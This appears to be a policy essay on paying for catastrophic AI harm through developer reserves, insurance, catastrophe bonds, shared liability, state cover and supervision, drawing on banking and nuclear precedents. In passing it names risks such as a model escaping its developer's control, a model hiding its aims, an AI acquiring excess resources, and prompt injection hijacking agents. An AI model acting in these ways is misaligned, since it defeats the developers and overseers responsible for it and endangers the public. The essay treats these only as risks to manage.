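A supervisor might be able to set a reserve for AI catastrophes without estimating their probability, as in bank stress tests. In those tests, the supervisor describes a severe recession, calculates what each bank would lose and requires enough capital to survive it, without having to decide whether such a recession happens once in 30 years or once in 100. An exercise like the one Carpenter and his co-authors propose could provide the scenario for AI. Somebody would still have to decide how severe the scenario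 should be, and this choice would largely determine the reserve. If the supervisor chose a disaster as costly as the $240 billion nuclear attack, a developer that owned $30 billion would need a reserve eight times that size.

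## Losses larger than a developer could cover

A developer that owns $30 billion cannot hold a reserve of $240 billion, even if a sensible stress test calls for one. But besides paying for harm after it happens, a capital charge can put a price on risk beforehand by making dangerous choices cost a developer more each year. It can do this even when the reserve is too small to cover the loss.

### From $5 billion to extinction

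Suppose the developer keeps $15 billion of its $30 billion in a required reserve, which costs the owners 5 cents a year per dollar. If its system does $5 billion of harm, the reserve covers the victims' losses in full, and they don't have to wait for the company to sell chips. Pricing the risk beforehand adds little to the owners' incentive to prevent the harm, because they already expect to pay for all of it, provided that courts would hold the developer liable.

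If the harm is $500 billion, the reserve would cover 3% of it, and everything the developer owns would cover 6%. Most of the harm would go uncompensated, but a yearly price can still give the developer a reason to reduce the risk, because it depends on the expected harm. At a 1% chance a year, the expected harm is $5 billion a year, about a tenth of OpenAI's annualised revenue. A developer that paid this as a fee would save $2.5 billion a year by halving the chance, far more than the $0.6 billion that precaution would cost. A reserve would need to reach $100 billion to cost the owners as much as the fee, and they have only $30 billion.

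No reserve could compensate anyone for human extinction, and the threat of losing the money would not deter the owners, since they would be dead too. But they would pay the yearly cost of holding the reserve beforehand, so, as in the earlier case without liability, a discount of just over $12 billion would make the precaution worth taking. The discount could persuade them to test a model for longer or not to build it.

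The supervisor would do better to ask what charge would change developers' decisions than to calculate one from the size of the harm, because the result would depend on how likely extinction is. If the supervisor valued each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would call for a charge of $8 billion, and a one-in-10,000 chance for $800 billion. Trout adds that measures against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction to the extent that the two risks are correlated. Better protection against the theft of model weights might reduce both risks, for example, while a fund for rebuilding power grids would not.

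Courts could also charge developers for a catastrophe before it happens. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages to get around the judgment-proof problem. Suppose careless testing leads to one $500 billion disaster for every 500 accidents that do $100 million of harm. A court that added $1 billion to the damages for each small accident would make developers pay for the disaster in advance. This works only if small accidents come first and a court can estimate how close each came to something worse.

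### What private insurers will cover

The largest property and liability policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions. Some companies combine several policies, but their total cover stays within Trout's ceiling of about $20 billion, which is 4% of a $500 billion loss. A loss of that size would also use up nearly half of the combined surplus of US property and casualty insurers, which was about $1.1 trillion and had to support all their policies.

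AI developers can get far less insurance. Trout expects insurers to stop supplying catastrophe cover somewhere above $500 million per developer. Developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. *End Silent AI*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick, describes a move away from "silent" cover, in which an old policy pays for AI damage because nobody thought to exclude it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The insurer Berkley went further and excluded AI completely from several kinds of professional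 and management liability cover.

LaPorte writes in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies, including requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) worries mainly that businesses without cover will hesitate to use AI. The exclusions could also increase developers' exposure, because a hospital whose insurer won't pay for damage by an AI agent has more reason to sue the agent's developer.

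In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. They think businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers shared data on incidents and agreed on standards. Many of the report's contributors work for insurers, brokers or a company that sells AI insurance. Trout and colleagues acknowledge a serious obstacle: three companies supply the models behind over 80% of deployments, so one fault could lead to claims on thousands of policies at once.

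### Who watches and who pays

Four alternatives to a reserve would draw on money from outside the developer. Developers could insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. They could sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens. The law could make them share any liability that one of them cannot pay, or the state could insure them for a premium.

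| | Who monitors | Who loses money | How the price responds to safety | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-held reserve | The supervisor | The developer's owners | The supervisor can lower the requirement | The developer's other assets pay until it is insolvent |
| Mutual insurer | The insurer and the other members | All the members | Premiums fall, or the insurer refuses cover | The developer pays until it is insolvent |
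| Catastrophe bond | Safety assessors and investors | Investors | A better safety score lowers the interest | The developer pays until it is insolvent |
| Shared residual liability | The other developers | The developer, then its rivals | A less risky developer owes less for its rivals' disasters | Victims go unpaid once the industry's money runs out |
| State premiums | A public agency | Taxpayers | The agency can lower the premium | The government decides whether to pay more |

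Unlike a reserve, each alternative gives outsiders a financial reason to watch the developer, but it also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss.

### A mutual insurer for frontier developers

Benjamin Franklin founded America's first mutual fire insurer in Philadelphia in 1752, and it encouraged people to build in brick, according to Trout, Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), they call for a similar mutual for AI, which they argue would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. Kvist and Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and employs Trout, so all three have a commercial interest in the spread of AI insurance.

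In an earlier article, which the company did not fund, Trout describes a law that would require each of the few leading developers to carry perhaps $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, including the biological attacks and infrastructure failures that insurers normally exclude. Ordinary insurers would probably not offer this cover, so the government would encourage the developers to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. If the developers failed to agree, the government would force insurers to form a pool, which would charge more than a mutual.

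Trout would not let developers meet the requirement with their own assets or through a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Either option would let the largest companies opt out and leave smaller ones with nobody to share the risk. More importantly, neither would do much to counter the race for market share or executives' overconfidence. In a mutual, the other members would at least lose money if one member's haste led to a disaster.

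The premium alone would do little to change developers' behavior. At the 6–10% of the policy limit that a few insurers might charge for smaller policies, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Even waiving the whole premium for a developer that took the $0.6 billion precaution would not cover the precaution's cost. The mutual would have more influence if it could refuse cover and the law barred uninsured developers from operating, but it would then resemble a licensing authority owned by the companies it licenses.

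Such an authority might be too lenient. Under a negligence rule, courts often compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can reduce claims by keeping standards low. Trout recognises this danger and prefers strict liability. A single insurer does have the advantage that no competitor can lure away the customers it has made safer. Trout cites studies finding that monopoly insurers spend more on preventing losses. The cover would pay 40% of a $5 billion loss and 0.4% of a $500 billion one.

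### The argument over cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers would make AI much safer. Their main evidence is cyber insurance. Insurers have found it hard to judge how secure a particular company is, so premiums depend heavily on things like its size and industry. A company that improves its security may therefore pay much the same premium. Pricing the risk of a particular AI developer would be at least as hard.

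Other sceptics point out that insurers sometimes charge too little to win customers, or help them avoid liability with box-ticking exercises. Insurers can also spread a danger they don't understand. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes how some insurers before 2008 guaranteed complex mortgage securities they could not properly assess. The guarantees made the securities more attractive to investors around the world, and some insurers later needed bailouts.

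Insurance also probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause unless the law holds them liable, according to comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025) on a California working group's draft report on frontier AI. An insurer that expects no claims has no reason to pay for inspections.

Defenders of insurance reply that insurers can require a precaution even if they can't price its effect. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard practice. Trout suggests that AI insurers could likewise insist on protections against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an AI agent. Trout notes that a government agency would also struggle to price AI risk, since developers have most of the expertise.

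AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (July 2026) makes a related case for compulsory insurance. Car insurers fund an institute that rates cars for safety, and they want accurate ratings because they pay for crashes. An assessor hired by a developer doesn't have this reason to be strict.

These examples make a stronger case for insuring against common accidents than against rare catastrophes. An insurer can easily check whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, and can learn from claims whether it helps. A car-safety institute can crash-test as many cars as it needs. But nobody has an equally simple safeguard against a model that hides its aims.

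### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors before a disaster. In AI Frontiers' proposal, a developer sets up a separate company that sells the bonds and keeps the proceeds in safe assets. The developer pays investors yearly interest. If a specified AI disaster happens, the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise, they get it back when the bond matures.

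The proposal assumes that investors in the bonds would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that on top, for total interest of 10–14%. At those rates, five developers each paying $10 million a year could raise $350 million to $500 million. The market might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, but even then it would cover at most 1% of a $500 billion loss.

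Each developer's interest rate would also depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of its safety practices. Suppose a developer pays 12% on $1 billion of bonds. If a better score halved the expected loss and investors still required the same multiple of that loss, the rate would fall to 6%, saving the developer $60 million a year, a tenth of the cost of the precaution. The index would also have to rely on the same uncertain safety tests as a reserve would.

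Choosing what triggers a payout is also difficult. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Paying as soon as a specified event occurs, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, is fast, but the event may not be a catastrophe. Paying when the whole industry's losses pass a threshold avoids arguments about who was responsible, but weakens each developer's reason to be careful. AI Frontiers suggests combining these triggers, for instance by setting money aside when a technical failure occurs and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

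Trout and colleagues think catastrophe bonds could supplement insurance but not replace inspections of developers. Investors know much less about a developer's systems than the developer does, and cover is expensive because they must put up all the money in advance. The bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. An AI disaster would probably also lower the price of technology shares, so investors could lose money on both the shares and the bonds.

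The safety index in AI Frontiers is also intended to reduce the risk of extinction. The bonds' market price could not reflect that risk, because if everyone died, investors who held the bonds would be no worse off than those who didn't. Only the index score could make a developer pay for the risk, so the index's designers would have to decide how much weight to give it.

### Making developers pay for each other's disasters

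When an insurer fails in the United States, a state guaranty association makes other insurers pay many of the failed insurer's claims. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes applying this idea to AI. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest.

Suppose there are five developers, each with $30 billion and a 1% chance a year of causing $500 billion of harm. Together they could pay $150 billion, so victims would get 30% of what they were owed instead of 6%. But any one disaster would ruin all five, so each would face about a 5% chance of ruin each year. If all five took the $0.6 billion precaution, that chance would fall to about 2.5%. The reduction is worth $0.75 billion a year to each company, so all of them would gain.

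A developer acting alone would still refuse to take the precaution, because it would gain only $0.15 billion a year by doing so, as before. The five developers would have to agree to take precautions and check that each one did. Friedman expects shared liability to lead to such agreements and suggests exempting them from antitrust law.

A developer would normally have to exhaust its own funds before the others paid anything, to limit moral hazard. Friedman allows for exceptions because a failing company might be close to a safety breakthrough, or less scrupulous rivals might buy its assets. The others could then lend the company money.

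Each developer's share of the bill would depend on its riskiness, which Friedman would approximate with computing power, number of model parameters and AI revenue. These mostly measure size, so a developer could lower its share by shrinking but not by testing its models for longer. Ruining all the developers at once might also do lasting damage, including to their safety research. As Friedman acknowledges, shared liability has little effect if courts rarely find the first developer liable.

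### The state as insurer of last resort

Private insurance premiums reflect losses only up to the policy's limit. If a disaster has a 1% chance each year of using up a $2 billion policy, a fair premium is $20 million a year. The premium is the same whether the disaster would do $5 billion or $500 billion of harm, because the insurer would pay $2 billion in either case.

Trout has proposed that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers risk-based premiums for disasters that no private insurer would cover. Trout accepts that, for the risk of extinction, these premiums would really be a tax on expected harm, which economists call a Pigouvian tax. The government could spend the money on safety research while it could still help.

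In the example of five developers, a premium equal to expected harm would raise $25 billion a year. After ten years without a disaster, the state would have collected half the cost of a $500 billion one and could borrow the rest. A private company that spent the premiums each year would be unable to pay, but a government that did the same could still raise taxes.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes federal cover above two private layers: compulsory liability insurance for frontier developers, and an industry pool for smaller, recurring losses. The government would pay only for rare disasters that exceeded both.

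State cover can make developers less careful if the premium ignores risk. Trout cites the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. A careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one, so Trout considers such funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation. According to Trout and colleagues, the US terrorism insurance programme is a straight subsidy to insurers, and there is evidence that it has created moral hazard.

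To set a risk-based premium, a public agency would have to estimate the chance of disaster, which is as hard for it as for anyone else. Trout suggests that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might help, but says they need much more work to be usable. They could not directly estimate the risk of extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that it would happen. Developers that wanted to pay less would also lobby the agency, whose staff would lose no money if they gave in.

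### The nuclear precedent

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines private insurance, shared liability and government help for nuclear accidents. Congress passed it partly because utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance. The Congressional Research Service (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance* give these figures for harm to the public:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
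|---|---|---|
| Primary cover | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Shared cover | All operators, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion from 95 reactors |
| Surcharge | All operators, up to $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Anything more | Congress decides on further relief | No fixed sum |

Operators pay for the second layer only after an accident. The Act caps the industry's liability at about $16.3 billion, the total of the first three layers. The cap helped attract private investment in nuclear power, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident caused $500 billion in damage, about 97% of it would exceed the cap and be left for Congress to consider.

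For the first layer, the Act accepts insurance, self-insurance or other proof that an operator can pay, according to the text reproduced by OpenJurist. A law for AI could similarly count a developer's own reserve as the first layer and put shared liability above it. But with five developers instead of 95 reactors, each would owe $3 billion towards a $15 billion second layer, and $100 billion towards one that covered a $500 billion loss.

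In theory, the cap weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. An operator whose reactor melts down owes the same $158 million per reactor as an operator that did nothing wrong, although it also loses the reactor. The effect could be large for AI. If the five developers shared liability for all the harm, each would gain $0.75 billion a year from an agreement to take the precaution. Capping each developer's loss at $3 billion would reduce that gain to $75 million, less than the $0.6 billion each would pay under the agreement.

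Trout thinks a high enough cap does little damage, because companies' safety efforts hardly change once the possible loss passes a certain size. A cap also weakens a company's incentive less if the company could not have paid much more than the cap. Neither argument does much to justify the cap in this example, where it removes nine-tenths of what each developer could lose.

Sharing the cost of accidents may also have made nuclear operators more careful. The blogger Aashish Reddy writes that they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry regulates itself, partly because one operator's negligence could cost all the others money. But the institute dates from 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, which gave operators other reasons to worry about how safely others ran their plants.

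It is therefore hard to tell whether the cap made American reactors less safe. Reactor safety has never depended on financial incentives alone, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every reactor, inspects it and can shut it down. No US agency has comparable powers over frontier AI models.

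## Who could impose and enforce a charge

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can raise a bank's capital buffer when the bank's managers control risk badly. It has no formula to prove that the amount is right, but the bank complies anyway. The PRA could withdraw the bank's permission to operate, has staff who monitor the bank all year, may treat one bank more harshly than another, and can expect the courts to respect its judgment. A supervisor of AI developers would need similar powers, and current AI laws grant few of them.

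In 1983 a federal appeals court struck down a US bank regulator's order requiring the First National Bank of Bellaire, in Texas, to hold capital of 7% of its assets, because the judges saw too little evidence that the bank needed it. Congress responded the same year with the International Lending Supervision Act, which lets regulators set a minimum for each bank at their discretion. In 1991 the same court held that it could no longer review such orders. An AI supervisor without a similar statute would probably face a lawsuit over its first large charge and have much weaker evidence to defend it than a bank regulator has.

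### What AI law allows in December 2026

| What an add-on needs | Banks | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licence to withdraw | A bank cannot take deposits without one | None | None, but the European Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| Continuous access | Supervisors can demand documents and question staff at any time | Published safety frameworks and incident reports, plus yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | The Commission can demand documents and test models |
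| Requirements for one firm | Pillar 2 | None | The Commission can order a developer to reduce a particular risk |
| Respect from courts | Strong | Untested | EU courts usually leave complex technical judgments to the Commission |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

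Schwarcz and Wolff point out that California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, which OpenAI earns in about ten minutes. New York's choice of agency is more promising for a capital rule. Bill text on the New York State Senate's website assigns oversight of AI developers to the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Its staff know how to set capital requirements, but the law doesn't authorize them to set one for an AI developer.

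The EU comes closest to bank supervision. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with OpenAI's revenue, 3% is about $1.5 billion, twice the yearly cost of holding a $15 billion reserve at 5 cents per dollar. But the Commission can fine developers only for breaking the rules, so a developer that follows them pays nothing, however much risk remains.

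None of these four laws requires a developer to hold capital, post a bond or buy insurance. Neither does the Future of Life Institute's model bill on strict liability, which Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) sets out in full. According to the sponsors' summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require risk frameworks, audits and incident reports. The summary mentions no financial requirement.

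California already imposes a similar charge on a narrower kind of AI. Its vehicle code requires companies testing driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million, through insurance, a bond or their own assets. Legislators could easily copy this rule for frontier developers, although insurers would find the risk harder to price than car crashes, which are frequent. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of AI laws up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. This suggests that a capital charge would meet resistance, because no developer currently holds a reserve for catastrophes.

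### A permanent team for each developer

Peter Wills argues for bank-style supervision in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. This would give officials the right to gather information and wide discretion over what to do with it. Wills accepts that such supervision is dangerous and would use it only where no other kind of regulation can work, the goal matters more than the risk of trusting officials with discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. He argues that frontier AI meets these conditions.

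Such a supervisor could do almost everything a Pillar 2 add-on needs. It might notice that a developer's safety staff keep losing arguments about release dates, demand the records, and raise the company's required reserve until the problem stops. Fixed reporting rules would not reveal this problem, and companies could learn to satisfy them without becoming safer.

The cost is manageable because there are few developers. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest US banking groups. Similar teams for five AI developers would need 75 to 100 people. Even if each person were paid $1 million a year, roughly what good AI engineers earn, the teams would cost at most $100 million a year, or 0.2% of OpenAI's revenue alone. Recruiting them on government salaries would be much harder.

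California lawmakers want to station independent safety auditors inside the leading AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). The auditors could supply the evidence for a capital charge, but someone else would need the power to set it.

### An industry body modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body, funded by fees, that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 US brokerage firms, all of which must be members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can change them.

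Several people proposed an AI equivalent in 2026. Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis wants a federally supervised, industry-funded standards body in which independent experts would review models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The administration then circulated a draft executive order, which The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes as stuck.

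*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed design. It proposes a body that any company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join. The body's staff would examine developers throughout each model's life, even if the model was used only in-house. Chatwell's revenue-based reserve would miss such models. A government supervisor could require the body to write a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and could write its own if the body failed to respond adequately.

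An AI body of this kind could impose a capital charge if Congress allowed it. FINRA already has a similar power. Under its Rule 4110, it can require an individual firm that holds customers' money to keep more capital than the SEC's minimum. None of the AI proposals includes such a rule. The closest is Thomas's (2026) suggestion, in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, that the body could require developers to spend a minimum share of revenue on safety. If the minimum were 5%, a company with OpenAI's revenue would spend $2.5 billion a year. That money would pay for research directly, but none of it would be left to compensate victims.

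Thomas thinks members would want the body to enforce its rules strictly against their rivals. A capital charge could make that motive too strong. A $10 billion add-on would leave a developer with $10 billion less to spend on chips, so competitors on the board would profit from voting to impose it. Independent board members would need a majority, as they have at FINRA, whose board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

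### The SEC's net capital rule

An AI regulator under the SEC would answer to an agency with its own tradition of capital regulation. The SEC's net capital rule is meant to ensure that a failing broker can close down and return its customers' property without a long bankruptcy. The calculation starts with the firm's assets minus its debts. It then excludes anything the firm could not sell quickly, such as buildings, and takes a percentage, or "haircut", off the value of its securities in case prices fall (15% for most shares). A broker whose net capital drops below its minimum must stop doing business.

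The SEC's method suits an AI developer better than a bank's capital ratio does. A bank rule would not have affected the hypothetical developer in the first section, which had cash of 30, debts of 20 and another 70 in chips, data centres and other assets. The SEC's method excludes the 70, leaving net capital of only 10. If the law required 50, the owners would have to supply another 40 and keep it in safe, liquid form. The rule works much like a reserve, and a company can't meet it with borrowed cash.

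The SEC's experience with internal models was worse. In 2004 it let the largest investment banks replace the standard haircuts with figures from their own risk models. In exchange, their parent companies agreed to let the SEC supervise the whole group, which it had no power to require. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined. By the end of September 2008, Lehman was bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had hurriedly found buyers, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

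The common criticism that the 2004 change caused the disaster by abolishing a limit on borrowing is mostly wrong. The supposed limit applied to the brokers, not their parent companies, and the US Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that several of the groups had borrowed more relative to their equity in 1998 than in 2006.

The SEC's inspector general identified a different failure by SEC staff, who had noticed Bear Stearns's growing concentration in mortgage securities but did not make it cut back. The firm had met the programme's capital and liquidity standards up to its collapse. The New York Times reported in October 2008 that the agency had assigned seven people to examine parent companies with combined assets of more than $4 trillion. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the programme in September 2008 and concluded that voluntary regulation does not work.

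This history counts against relying on a voluntary agreement among AI developers to enforce a charge. Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor such an agreement until Congress acts. A voluntary body could write tests and share information, but a member could leave if the body tried to charge it billions of dollars.

### Anthropic's draft bill and its rivals

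In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend a model (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026).

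Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. It would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer and its users. US bank regulators were in roughly this position before Congress changed the law in 1983.

Under this scheme, the department could not set standards for safe models or impose financial requirements such as a capital charge. Its only options would be to do nothing or ask a judge for a ban. A charge is most useful between those two extremes, when a danger is real but not imminent. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so a state that required a reserve might be unable to shut down a developer that refused to hold one. Anthropic has promised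 to rewrite the part that overrides state law after critics called it too broad.

In the bill's defence, a company that the government has just ordered to take two models off the market has reason to want a judge involved. Some of the draft's provisions, on security and automated AI research, are also stronger than those in the FRONTIER Act.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) offers more to build on. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license the organisations that assess the largest developers. These assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. A capital charge would need a similar estimate, which would be just as hard to make. Because the Under Secretary would license assessors rather than developers, the official could shut down a lax assessor more easily than a reckless developer.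 The Act also counts a company's affiliates when measuring its size, which would make it harder for a developer to avoid the rules by moving a model into a small subsidiary.

Other bills would create stronger checks on the release of models. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators Hawley and Blumenthal want to require Department of Energy tests before a powerful model goes on sale (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Congress could require developers to prove they hold a reserve before a model clears either check.

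### Pressure through banks and insurers

Financial supervisors could act without waiting for an AI regulator, by raising capital requirements for companies they already supervise that use risky models. The Center for American Progress has listed powers that US financial regulators could apply to AI under existing law. Banks that had to hold more capital for using a poorly tested model would ask its developer for better evidence, or buy from a rival.

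The general capital rules would not impose a charge for model risk by themselves. In the EU and the UK, the requirement for operational risk depends only on the size of a bank's business, so a bank that replaces its clerks with a less reliable AI agent needs no extra capital. Supervisors would have to use Pillar 2, which lets them set additional requirements for individual banks. In the United States, they would also have to decide how to treat generative AI, which the latest guidance on model risk excludes. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants Congress to reverse that exclusion and warns that many banks' decisions now depend on a few outside models.

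The bank in the earlier example has €2 billion of income and an operational risk requirement of €270 million. If its supervisor added 10% because nobody had properly assessed its AI supplier, the bank would need another €27 million of capital. At an extra cost of 8 percentage points, that capital would cost about €2.2 million a year, so the bank would pay up to that much more for a supplier with better evidence. Nearly 280 such banks would be needed to match the $0.6 billion cost of the precaution in the $200 billion example, if a euro is treated as a dollar.

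The banks also have little bargaining power, because three companies supply most of the models in use. Tsalidis notes that developers routinely use contracts to push liability onto business customers, who have limited means of testing the models. The model bill would void clauses that shift its liability onto customers.

Supervisors can sometimes oversee suppliers directly. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, they oversee technology companies that many financial firms depend on. Their first list of these companies, published in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

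This route works best for harm that passes through a regulated customer, such as a chatbot that misleads savers or an agent that corrupts payment records. It does nothing about a research model that escapes before release, a criminal who downloads open weights, or harm at a hospital that never borrowed from the bank. The most dangerous uses of AI are unlikely to be those that banks obtain from approved suppliers.

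### Rich companies, foreign companies and free models

Companies that already have plenty of cash can hold a reserve most easily. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, warns against AI rules that lock in a few incumbents at the public's expense. Thomas replies that compliance costs hardly matter to companies that spend billions on computing. That is true of paperwork, but a $15 billion reserve would matter even to these companies.

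Scaling the charge to AI spending would make it more manageable for smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act's top tier starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years and $5 billion in revenue. A developer just above both thresholds might spend $3.3 billion a year on AI, so a 20% reserve would be about $0.7 billion. A flat $15 billion reserve would exceed its AI spending over all three years. Even a proportional reserve would cost a start-up more per dollar than Alphabet, because start-ups pay more to raise money. It would also undercharge a small company with a very dangerous model.

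Developers might move abroad to avoid a charge. A law can discourage this by covering any company that sells its model in the law's territory, wherever the company is based, as the EU AI Act does. Tsalidis would go further and apply liability wherever residents suffer the harm. Neither approach stops a company from moving its research to a country that doesn't regulate it, and the worst accidents may start during research. UK capital rules had a similar weakness, since foreign banks' branches replaced about a third of the lending that the rules discouraged.

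Foreign competitors raise a harder problem. When the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, AI shares fell, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said America was "tying itself in knots" over government approval of models. A government-backed developer may not care what a reserve costs, because its owners do not need a commercial return.

Thomas would put the burden on whoever offers a model to Americans. Cloud companies could host a foreign model only if it met US rules, and a public register would list the open-weight models that had passed. A capital rule could work the same way, with the host holding the reserve. This would cover most business use but miss anyone who runs a downloaded model on private machines. Nobody has proposed a capital rule that could reach them.

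### Capture and political misuse

Supervisors who spend years with one company may come to share its views or hope to work there. Because there are only a handful of developers, each has great influence over any body that regulates them. Thomas answers that a small industry is also easier for the public to watch, and wants whistleblower protection and independent board members. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that, without licensing, private auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

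Capital charges are especially vulnerable to regulatory capture because regulators can adjust them. A captured official could cut a developer's reserve from $15 billion to $12 billion and cite a better test score, and few outsiders could tell whether the cut was a favour. Allowing a banned model to go on sale would be harder to disguise, because the official would have to explain the decision in public.

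Governments could also misuse the power to set charges to punish companies they dislike. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI changed another at the government's request. Both companies thought the measures excessive, according to Claims Journal. *If AI is going to destroy humanity...* (Pringle, 2026) recounts that in September Trump attacked Anthropic's Dario Amodei on social media, days after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. An official who could set each developer's reserve at will could follow such an attack by raising that company's reserve.

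The obvious protections are a published formula, written reasons and an appeal to a court. Each makes a Pillar 2 add-on less useful, because the add-on is meant to cover faults that no formula anticipated. Thomas looks to the industry body's board for independence, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies. But the constitution requires a government agency to approve the body's rules, so the president's appointees could still veto them.

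A reserve has an advantage over a ban because a mistake costs the developer less. Suppose a court takes six months to cancel an unjustified $10 billion add-on. At a holding cost of 5% a year, the developer loses $0.25 billion and gets the rest back. A six-month ban on its best model could cost it far more. The law could therefore require developers to comply first and appeal afterwards.

### When to charge and when to forbid

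Putting a price on something can make it seem permitted. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini report an experiment in which six day-care centres in Haifa introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently begun to treat lateness as a service they had paid for rather than an imposition on the staff. A developer with a $15 billion reserve might likewise feel entitled to release a model that its own safety team opposed.

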